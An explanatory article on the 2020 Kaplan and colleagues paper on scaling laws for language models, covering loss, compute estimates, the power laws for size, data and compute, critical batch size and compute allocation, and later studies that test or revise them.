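# "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan and others, 2020): claims and findings

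## What did the paper measure, and how?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, measures how a language model's accuracy depends on its size, the amount of text it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The AI company OpenAI published the study on January 23, 2020. Its central result is that prediction error falls along smooth, simple curves as each of the three quantities grows, so measurements on small models can be used to forecast the error of larger ones.

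The paper has ten authors. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford built the optimized version of the network, and Radford also prepared the text with Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess. Tom Henighan ran the comparison with an older type of network, and Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout. Kaplan, who was at Johns Hopkins University as well as OpenAI, had spent the first 15 years of his career in theoretical physics, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. In a June 2025 talk, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, he recalled "just sort of asking the dumbest possible question." Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were among the OpenAI employees who left to found the AI company Anthropic in 2021, according to Contrary Research.

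Large training runs are expensive, so developers want to predict the results before paying for them. They want to know, for example, whether a model ten times larger would be much better or only slightly better, and whether the money would be better spent on collecting text. Kaplan and others (2020) trained many small and medium-sized models, fitted a curve to their errors and extended the curve. This approach has since become routine. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how researchers use small runs to choose the design and settings of large ones, and warns that the training set-up, the optimization method and the equation being fitted can each change the resulting law. How far to trust the 2020 results therefore depends on the details of the set-up.

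### Loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their text averaged 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

The loss is the average error of these predictions. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm and flip the sign. Then average over all the tokens. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it as

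L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens predicted. This quantity is called the cross-entropy, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Lower is better.

If a model predicts three tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the errors are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and the loss is their average, 2.30. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 10, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of zero would require giving a probability of 1 to every correct token, which no model can do because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss.

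Kaplan and colleagues computed the loss on 660 million tokens of text kept out of training. They averaged it over a context of 1,024 tokens, so the average includes predictions made with almost no preceding text and others made with about a thousand tokens of it. They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web. They did not establish how a given drop in loss translates into skill at useful tasks, which they named as a question for later research.

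### Size, data and compute

The model size N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Nearly all the models in the paper are Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer takes in and puts out a list of d numbers for every token. (d is the width of the model.) In the standard design, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens has 4d² parameters, and the part that then processes each token separately has 8d². A model therefore has about

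N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × d²

parameters. With 48 layers of width 1,600, the shape of the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, this comes to 1.47 billion.

The formula leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens and their positions into the lists of numbers that the layers process. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them from N because the trends were cleaner without them. The exclusion makes little difference for the 48-layer model, where embeddings add only 82 million parameters, but a large difference for the smallest models. The smallest had 768 non-embedding parameters, which is what a single layer of width 8 would have, and a model of that width needs about 410,000 embedding parameters.

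D is the number of tokens in the training dataset, and C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. C can be estimated from the other two by counting:

1. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum. That is 2 operations per parameter for each token, or 2N for the whole network.
2. To learn from the prediction, the training program works backward through the network and calculates how a change in each parameter would have changed the loss. This takes two multiplications and two additions per parameter, one pair for the parameter itself and one to carry the calculation back to the previous layer. That is another 4N.
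3. The total is 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND.

In this formula, D must count every token the model processes, including repeats from multiple passes through the dataset. Kaplan and colleagues therefore write the estimate as C ≈ 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of training steps.

The standard training run in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to 524,288 tokens per step and 131 billion in all. A run of this length would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations (6 × 1.47 billion × 131 billion) for the 1.47-billion-parameter model. The paper measures compute in PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so this run would take about 13 PF-days. That is small by present standards. McCandlish said in December 2026 that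 most of that year's Claude models had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, a limit about 86,000 times the compute of the 2020 run, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The estimate omits the operations that compare each token with the others in its context and those that turn the network's final output into scores for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. By the paper's operation counts, each would add about 5% to the estimate for the 48-layer model. For a model with 2 layers of width 128, also in the study, the comparisons would add about two thirds, and the scoring would take about 16 times as many operations as everything the estimate includes. C therefore approximates total compute well for the large models but poorly for the smallest.

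### Power laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. The paper's law for model size has the form

L = (N_c / N)^α

where N_c is a constant and α, the exponent, sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = α log N_c − α log N. This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line. The losses below are invented, but they fall at about the rate that Kaplan and colleagues found for model size.

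| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Log of parameters | Log of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 10 million | 3.36 | 7 | 0.53 |
| 100 million | 2.82 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 1 billion | 2.37 | 9 | 0.37 |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 0.84. The gains shrink from 0.64 nats to 0.54 and then 0.45, and each one takes ten times as many parameters as the last. In the final column, the steps are equal apart from rounding. Someone with only the first three rows could draw a line through them and predict the fourth, which makes a power law useful for planning. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the range they tested, but the line cannot go on forever, because it heads toward zero and the irreducible loss is above zero.

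Performance follows a power law in one quantity only when the others are not limiting it. For example, a model trained on a few pages of text will do badly however many parameters it has. Much of the experimental design follows from this requirement.

### The experiments

The training text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. A page qualified if its link had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's approval score, a rough sign that people found it interesting or useful. The collection held 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and the standard training run was long enough to go through it nearly six times.

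| What the researchers varied | Range | What they held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters | The full dataset, with training to near convergence |
| Dataset size | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | One model shape, 36 layers of width 1,280 (about 700 million parameters) |
| Shape | Depth, width and internal proportions | Model size |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens for most runs, with some as short as 8 | |
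| Batch size | 524,288 tokens for most runs, with other values for two models | The loss to be reached |

A model has converged when further training no longer noticeably lowers its loss. Convergence is a matter of degree, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually stop training when the loss is about 2% above what unlimited training would give. Their own largest models had not fully converged, so they excluded these models when fitting the curve for model size.

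To measure the effect of dataset size, they trained models on fixed subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the loss on the held-out text stopped falling. Past that point a model overfits, which means it improves on the text it has already processed and gets worse on new text. In other runs they varied model size and dataset size together. The evidence on dataset size is thinner than the evidence on model size (N), because it covers a factor of about 1,000 rather than about two million, and because their combined formula fitted poorly at the smallest subset, where a full pass through the text took only 40 training steps.

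The shape experiments compared models with similar parameter counts but very different depths and widths. One of the billion-parameter models had 6 layers of width 4,288, and another had 207 layers of width 768.

To measure how loss depends on compute, the researchers reused their existing training runs. They had recorded the loss throughout training, so for any budget C they could look up each model at the step where it had used that much compute, S = C/(6NB), and pick the model with the lowest loss. A weakness of this method comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made in training. The rate rose over the first 3,000 steps and then declined gradually to zero at the end of the run. A model measured mid-run therefore still had a learning rate well above zero, whereas a run planned to end at that point would have lowered it sooner. Kaplan and colleagues found that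 the choice of schedule made little difference to models trained to convergence. They did not try higher learning rates for shorter runs, and they acknowledged that the best rate might differ there.

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. Kaplan and colleagues put this variation at roughly 0.02 nats in one place and 0.05 in another. Both figures are tiny compared with the differences between small and large models, but large enough to make two similar designs hard to compare.

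### Earlier work

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study from the Chinese technology company Baidu, had already found power laws in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition as the training data grew. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they wanted to estimate how much data and compute a given improvement would require. In their language experiments, the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the dataset size, so a model eight times larger would go with about 20 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that about 5 times as much would be enough. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Hestness and colleagues used older types of network and searched for the model size that best fitted each dataset, while Kaplan and colleagues asked how much data a model needs to avoid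 a penalty from overfitting.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size and data in a single formula for error. The core of the formula is a sum of three terms: one that shrinks as a power of the data, one that shrinks as a power of the model size, and a constant for the error that remains however large both become. They fitted it to models with up to a sixteenth of the full parameter count and up to an eighth of the data, and it predicted the errors of the larger runs to within about 5% on average. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters and learned from 100 million words. The 2020 paper used models more than 30 times larger and a dataset of 16 billion words, and it added compute to the quantities that such formulas could predict.

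## How does loss depend on model size, data and architecture?

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for model size, data and compute.

| Limiting quantity | Law | Conditions | Effect of doubling it | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample data, training to near convergence | 5.1% lower loss | 9,000 times |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | A large model, with training stopped when the loss on held-out text stops falling | 6.4% lower loss | 1,500 times |
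| Compute, in PF-days | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Ample data, the best model size for the budget, small batches | 3.4% lower loss | 1 million times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. To halve the loss, N must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), which is about 9,000. A model with 1 million parameters would have a loss of about 4 nats, and reaching 2 nats would take nearly 10 billion parameters, several times more than the largest model in the study. A 5% reduction in loss is still useful because it lowers the perplexity by a larger proportion, from 10.8 to 9.5 at 1 billion parameters.

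The constants have no deep meaning because they depend on the vocabulary, and splitting text into different tokens changes the average loss per token. The value 8.8 × 10^13 is the number of parameters at which the model-size law gives a loss of exactly 1 nat. For the compute law, a direct fit to the training runs, which all used the same batch size, gave an exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues recommended 0.050 for predictions, after adjusting for the compute wasted by a poorly chosen batch size.

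### The irreducible loss

Under these laws, loss approaches zero as scale increases, although the irreducible loss is above zero. The law for model size gives a loss of 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and half a nat at 9,000 times that size.

Later in 2020, a larger OpenAI team added the missing term. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and fitted

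L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is model size or compute and L∞ is the irreducible loss. The part above L∞ is the reducible loss. Some of their fits for model size are below, in nats per token.

| Data | Fitted loss |
|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12 + (80 / N)^0.24 |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 + (63 / N)^0.13 |
| Video | 1.01 + (37,000 / N)^0.24 |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.28 + (11,000 / N)^0.16 |
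| Language | (1.47 × 10^14 / N)^0.070 |

In information theory, L∞ corresponds to the entropy of the data, or its built-in unpredictability, and the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a Transformer of unlimited size with unlimited data would match the data perfectly. According to the fit for the smallest images, a model with 1 billion parameters is only 0.02 nats per token above L∞, or about 4 nats for a whole image of 192 tokens. For a 32 × 32 image, the corresponding gap is about 360 nats.

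The floors are estimates, and some are unreliable. For the 8 × 8 images, the fits for model size and compute give almost the same floor (3.12 and 3.13), but for the mathematics problems they give 0.28 and 0.14. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful floor even with results from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model from 2020.

The exponent in a scaling law depends heavily on whether the formula includes a floor, meaning an amount of loss that larger models cannot remove. The 2020 law gives losses of 4.02 nats at 1 million parameters and 2.38 at 1 billion. A curve with a hypothetical floor of 1.7 nats could pass through the same two points, but its exponent would be 0.18 instead of 0.076. Between those sizes, the two curves would differ by at most 0.14 nats. At a trillion parameters, the pure power law would give 1.41 nats and the curve with a floor 1.90. Exponents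 from studies that subtract a floor are therefore not comparable with those of Kaplan and colleagues.

Larger models can keep improving in useful ways even when their loss flattens. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognize objects, and the error on this task kept falling as a power law of model size, even at sizes where the original loss had begun to level off.

### Model size and data together

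To describe what happens when both model size and data are limited, Kaplan and colleagues combined the two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Kaplan and others refitted all four constants and got α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. With these values, the formula gives the following losses.

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
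|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.65 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.96 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion | 3.48 | 2.79 | 2.42 |

Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.03 nats with 100 million tokens of data, but by 0.37 nats with 10 billion. Extra data likewise lowers the smallest model's loss only slightly.

Many formulas could behave this way. Kaplan and colleagues chose theirs on three principles:

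1. **Rescaling.** A change of vocabulary should multiply the loss by an overall factor, and the formula can absorb such a factor into N_c and D_c.
2. **Limits.** With unlimited data, the formula should reduce to the law for model size. With an unlimited model, it should reduce to the law for data.
3. **A simple form for large datasets.** As D grows, the penalty for limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D, with further corrections in 1/D², 1/D³ and so on. The reasoning is that overfitting comes from random variation in the sample of text, and this variation shrinks as 1/D.

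Kaplan and others called the principle about large datasets speculative. It assumes that the dataset's limited size matters more than other sources of error, such as the noise from using small batches. The principle is also why the formula raises the N term inside the brackets to a power but not the D term. A more symmetrical formula would have needed a fifth constant. They thought the best argument for their formula was that it fitted the data well.

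The rule for avoiding overfitting comes from dividing L(N, D) by the loss with unlimited data:

L(N, D) / L(N, ∞) = [1 + (N / N_c)^0.74 × D_c / D]^0.103

The right-hand side depends on N and D only through N^0.74 / D, so the data must grow as N^0.74 to keep the penalty constant. A model with eight times the parameters needs 8^0.74 = 4.7 times the data, rounded in the paper to 5. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep the penalty to about 2%, which is close to the variation between runs with different random starting values. This comes to 4.9 billion tokens for a model with 125 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 23 billion tokens, roughly the whole of WebText2.

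A developer can use the rule to work out how much text a model needs to avoid a penalty when training continues until the loss stops improving. Finding the best way to use a fixed compute budget requires a separate calculation. The rule also depends on the training method. All the models in this experiment used 10% dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and the researchers did not adjust that percentage for model or dataset size.

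The formula fit poorly on the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that loss may follow a different pattern on datasets this small, because models overfitted very early in these runs.

### Other kinds of text

Larger models also improved on text from sources outside their training data. The models were trained on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users liked, and also tested on English Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web. As the models grew, the loss on each of these fell with nearly the same exponent as the loss on WebText2, and the gap widened only very slowly.

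Kaplan and others also compared fully trained models of different sizes with a single large model at various points in training. Small, fully trained models and large, partly trained ones with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other texts. Depth did not affect this relationship in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. A 12-layer model overfitted one of the book collections, which the researchers did not see in any other experiment. These tests support using WebText2 loss as a general measure of how well a model predicts English text, but they do not cover other languages or specialized material.

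### The shape of the network

To test the effect of model shape, Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth, the number of attention heads (parallel units that combine information from different tokens) and the size of the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, and a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600.

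However, lowering the loss by even 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters under the paper's law for model size, or about 80% more compute under its law for compute. The finding means that shape matters much less than a tenfold or hundredfold change in size, but a developer with a fixed budget could still gain from choosing the shape well.

The result also depends on leaving the embedding parameters out of N. Consider two small models with about 7 million parameters each, counting embeddings:

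| Model | Embedding parameters | Other parameters (N) | Loss by the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of width 128 | 6.56 million | 0.39 million | 4.31 |
| 8 layers of width 112 | 5.74 million | 1.20 million | 3.96 |

A graph of loss against total parameters would exaggerate the effect of depth, because the deeper model also has three times as many parameters in its layers as the shallower one. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against N, which excludes embeddings, models of different depths fell on a single line, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width. The researchers inferred that embeddings could be made smaller without harming performance. Excluding embeddings from the parameter count later turned out to distort the paper's advice on compute.

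The best ratio of width to number of layers also depends on the type of data. Henighan and colleagues found that it was about 5 for images and mathematics, compared with about 100 for language.

### Later tests of shape

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer an explanation for the weak effect of shape. They write the loss as

L = L₀ + a / D^(1/3) + b / width + c / layers

where L₀ is the irreducible loss and a, b and c are constants. In their account, a wider model has more room to keep different concepts apart, and additional layers average out one another's errors. Since N is about 12 × layers × width², making a model 1% wider at a fixed size means giving up about 2% of its layers. The width term then falls by 1% and the layer term rises by 2%. The best shape is the one where these changes cancel, which happens when the width term is twice the layer term.

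Liu and Gore fitted the formula to models from Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and data. The best width was about 64 times the number of layers. Near the best shape the two effects almost cancel, so widths from 20 to 180 times the number of layers added less than 5% to the reducible loss. The 48-layer model from 2020, with a width-to-layer ratio of 33, is inside this range, and the 6-layer model, with a ratio of 715, is far outside it. Kaplan and colleagues measured their 3% against the whole loss, so it isn't directly comparable with this 5%. If 1.7 of a model's 2.3 nats were irreducible, 3% of the whole loss would be more than a tenth of the reducible loss.

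In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) report a larger effect. They trained 30 Transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 reached a loss of 2.30 nats, while one with 64 layers of width 2,816 reached 2.42. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, which would explain about 0.01 nats of the gap. Under the 2020 law, reducing the loss by 0.12 nats at this level would take a model about twice as large. Yet both shapes are within the range that Liu and Gore found to be nearly equivalent.

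The training method may account for some of the difference. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape, and a rate that suits a shallow network may be wrong for a deep one. They also ran each model with only one random seed, which matters most where the differences are small. At width 512, a 24-layer model had a loss 0.033 nats higher than a 16-layer model, but Kaplan and colleagues had seen differences of 0.02 to 0.05 nats between otherwise identical runs.

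Researchers also disagree about how shape should change with size. Kaplan and colleagues suggested keeping the ratio of width to depth roughly constant, so a model with 1,000 times the parameters would have 10 times the layers. The exponents that Fahim and Karim derived imply only about 3 times the layers. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters and found that the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of model size. At that rate, a model with 1,000 times the parameters would have about 24 times the layers. However, the models tested were small and processed text byte by byte, and other proportions changed along with depth and width. None of these rules is well enough established to replace testing several shapes.

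### Other types of network

The finding about shape applies only to Transformers. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can directly access every earlier token in its context. With the same data and context length, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use.

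Recurrent Transformers, which apply the same parameters several times, differed less in performance from standard Transformers. They did slightly better with the same number of parameters but slightly worse with the same amount of compute, because each reuse of a parameter takes additional operations.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between LSTMs and Transformers changes with compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a separate power law to each type of network.

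| Network | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer one saves roughly the same share of compute at every scale. The LSTM has a lower exponent, so its disadvantage grows with scale. It needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to come within 3.4 nats of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5 nats.

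Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that switching from LSTMs to 2020-style Transformers had made training 352 times more efficient. That figure is uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the estimate. They also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. Longer sequences might have shown a wider gap, since the LSTMs in the 2020 paper fell behind Transformers later in the context.

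Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few for each token. Such a model can have many more parameters without a matching increase in compute, so a single value of N no longer describes both parameter count and compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any models of this kind, but assumed from earlier studies that the design halves the compute needed at every scale.

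Some networks with a memory of fixed size avoid the weakness of LSTMs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, in 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models had a lower loss for the same compute throughout the range. Some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The Transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design.

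The xLSTM's advantage came largely from needing less compute to process text. The compute a Transformer uses to compare tokens grows with the square of the context length, while the equivalent compute in an xLSTM grows in proportion to the length. With the same total compute, Beck and colleagues could therefore train a larger xLSTM on about as many tokens. When they plotted loss against the number of parameters for the best model of each type at each amount of compute, the points lay close to a single line.

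## Why did the paper recommend large models and short training?

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a small model for a long time or a large one for a short time. In 2020, researchers usually trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that this wastes compute, and that a larger model reaches a lower loss with the same compute if training stops while its loss is still falling.

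### Larger models learn from fewer tokens

A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer training tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones reached the same loss in fewer steps and with fewer tokens. A very large model needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest model that could reach the same loss. Henighan and colleagues later found that larger models also learned faster on images, video and mathematics.

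One formula describes the learning curves of all the models:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, N_c is 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c is 2,100. The first term is the converged loss, which the model would approach with unlimited training and data. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. The second term does not depend on model size, N, so models of every size approach their own converged loss at the same rate. Larger models have lower loss after the same number of steps because their converged loss is lower.

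The formula gives these results for a target of 3 nats:

| Parameters | Converged loss | Steps to reach 3 nats | Compute relative to the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.35 | Never reaches it | |
| 50 million | 2.96 | 130,000 | 3.9 |
| 100 million | 2.80 | 18,000 | 1.1 |
| 145 million | 2.72 | 11,000 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 2.35 | 3,700 | 2.2 |

The 50-million-parameter model takes 35 times as many steps as the largest one because it has to train almost to the lowest loss it can reach. But each step of the largest model uses 20 times as much compute, so a model of intermediate size needs the least compute overall. The figure of 3,700 steps is the least reliable, since the formula fits poorly early in training.

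The argument considers only average loss, which may understate the advantage of size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes experiments that added tasks to the training text at different frequencies. Larger models simply learned the frequent tasks faster. When a task appeared only about once per batch, the smaller models eventually stopped improving on it, and larger models did better on it even at the same overall loss.

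### Critical batch size

The standard batch of 524,288 tokens was too large for some stages of training and too small for others. Kaplan and colleagues had to correct for this before working out how to divide compute.

At each step, the training program uses a batch of text to estimate which change in the parameters would lower the loss. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so doubling it roughly halves the number of steps needed. A very large batch already gives an accurate estimate, so doubling it doubles the compute per step for little gain. The critical batch size marks the transition. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with the equation

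(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

where S and E are the steps and training examples (here, tokens) used to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest steps possible, with huge batches, and E_min is the fewest tokens possible, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. At that size both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

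For Transformers, Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size on two models and found that it depended on the loss but not directly on model size:

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

The critical batch size is about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 nats and 1.1 million at 3 nats. A run with the standard batch therefore used nearly three times the minimum compute to reach 4 nats, but 1.5 times to reach 3.

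The waste was greatest at high losses, and the small models had the higher losses. Removing the waste therefore lowers the compute figures more for small models than for large ones, so the same range of model sizes covers a wider range of compute. The best model size then grows more slowly with compute. Its exponent fell from 0.88 to 0.73, so with ten times the compute, the best model has 5.4 times the parameters instead of 7.6.

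Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found a similar shift in the experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Using the 2020 method of counting compute, they got an exponent of 0.835 on one dataset with the 2020 batch size, and 0.717 when they tuned the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size. The adjustment was therefore about right as a correction for batch size.

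Later work only partly supports the 2020 paper's account of the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a newer formula for loss. Under the 2020 formula, a larger model trained on the same number of tokens should have a larger critical batch size because its loss is lower, but these studies found that model size had little effect on it.

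In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues restarted training from saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using various batch sizes. In both models the critical batch size rose quickly and then leveled off at around 17 million tokens. Porian and colleagues also found that batches could be too small, whereas the 2018 theory treats every batch well below the critical size as about equally efficient. Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned against relying on their batch-size formula far outside the range of losses they measured.

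### Dividing a fixed budget

The rule for dividing compute follows from the learning-curve formula:

1. Fix the compute budget C. Since C = 6NBS, the budget pays for S = C / (6NB) steps.
2. Substitute this for S in L(N, S), with the batch at its critical size. The loss now depends only on the choice of N.
3. Suppose N increases by 1%. The first term of the formula falls by 0.077%. The budget now pays for 1% fewer steps, so the second term rises by 0.76%.
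4. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. This happens when 0.077 times the first term equals 0.76 times the second, so the second term is about a tenth of the first.

(The critical batch size also depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the batch size drops out of step 3.)

At any budget, then, training should stop when the loss is about 10% above the converged loss. By the same formulas, lowering the loss by 1% while keeping this proportion requires 14% more parameters, 5% larger batches and 1.3% more steps. Most of the additional compute goes to model size because loss falls so slowly as models grow.

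The rounded constants imply that N should grow as C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.71 from the formula and 0.73 from a direct fit to their training runs. The two results support each other but are not independent, since both come from the same runs and use the same batch-size adjustment.

### Stopping at 10% instead of 2%

The last part of training takes a lot of compute. According to the formula, a model with 1 billion parameters comes within 10% of its converged loss after 14,000 steps and within 2% after 118,000. Kaplan and colleagues compared stopping at 10% with stopping at the usual 2%, for models that reach the same loss. The model stopped at 10% has 2.7 times as many parameters but needs 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute.

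*Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), a separate study, also recommends training very large models and stopping well short of convergence. Because a larger model needs more compute each time someone uses it, the study proposes compressing the model heavily after training, for example by storing its parameters less precisely.

A model does not have to be exactly the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A developer who expects heavy use might choose the smaller end of that range, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The larger end suits a developer who has plenty of machines and wants to finish training quickly, because a model 2.2 times the best size needs 45% fewer training steps.

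### The allocation rule

With compute in PF-days, the recommended model size and number of training tokens are

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73

D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27

Here C is the minimum compute, which is the amount the run would need with very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute. The number of tokens is the batch size times the number of steps, so its growth comes from growth in those two quantities.

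| Increase in compute | Parameters | Tokens | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 5.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion times | 3.7 million times | 270 times | 145 times | 1.9 times |

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of training steps grows very slowly as compute increases, and may not grow at all. This matters in practice because steps must run one after another, whereas many machines can split a large batch. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

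Henighan and colleagues found exponents for model size of 0.64 to 0.75 on images, video and mathematics, and concluded that the rule was not specific to language. But Porian and colleagues point out that this study and Kaplan's share some choices of method that raise the exponent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where the laws contradict each other

The allocation rule cannot hold at very large compute budgets, because the compute law eventually predicts a loss below the minimum that the data law allows for the number of tokens used. At 1 PF-day, the rule sets the training data at 20 billion tokens, and the compute law predicts a loss of 2.66 nats, above the data law's minimum of 2.12. At 1 million PF-days, the rule sets it at about 830 billion tokens, and the compute law predicts 1.33 nats, below the minimum of 1.49.

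The same conflict appears in the rule for avoiding overfitting, which requires data to grow as N^0.74, or C^0.54 for models of the best size. The allocation rule increases data only as C^0.27, so a developer following it would eventually have too little data to avoid overfitting, even without using any text twice.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the compute and data laws meet at around 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten. With the token formula above, the laws meet at about 11,000 PF-days but only 250 billion tokens. With a slightly different version elsewhere in the paper, 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, they meet at about 106,000 PF-days.

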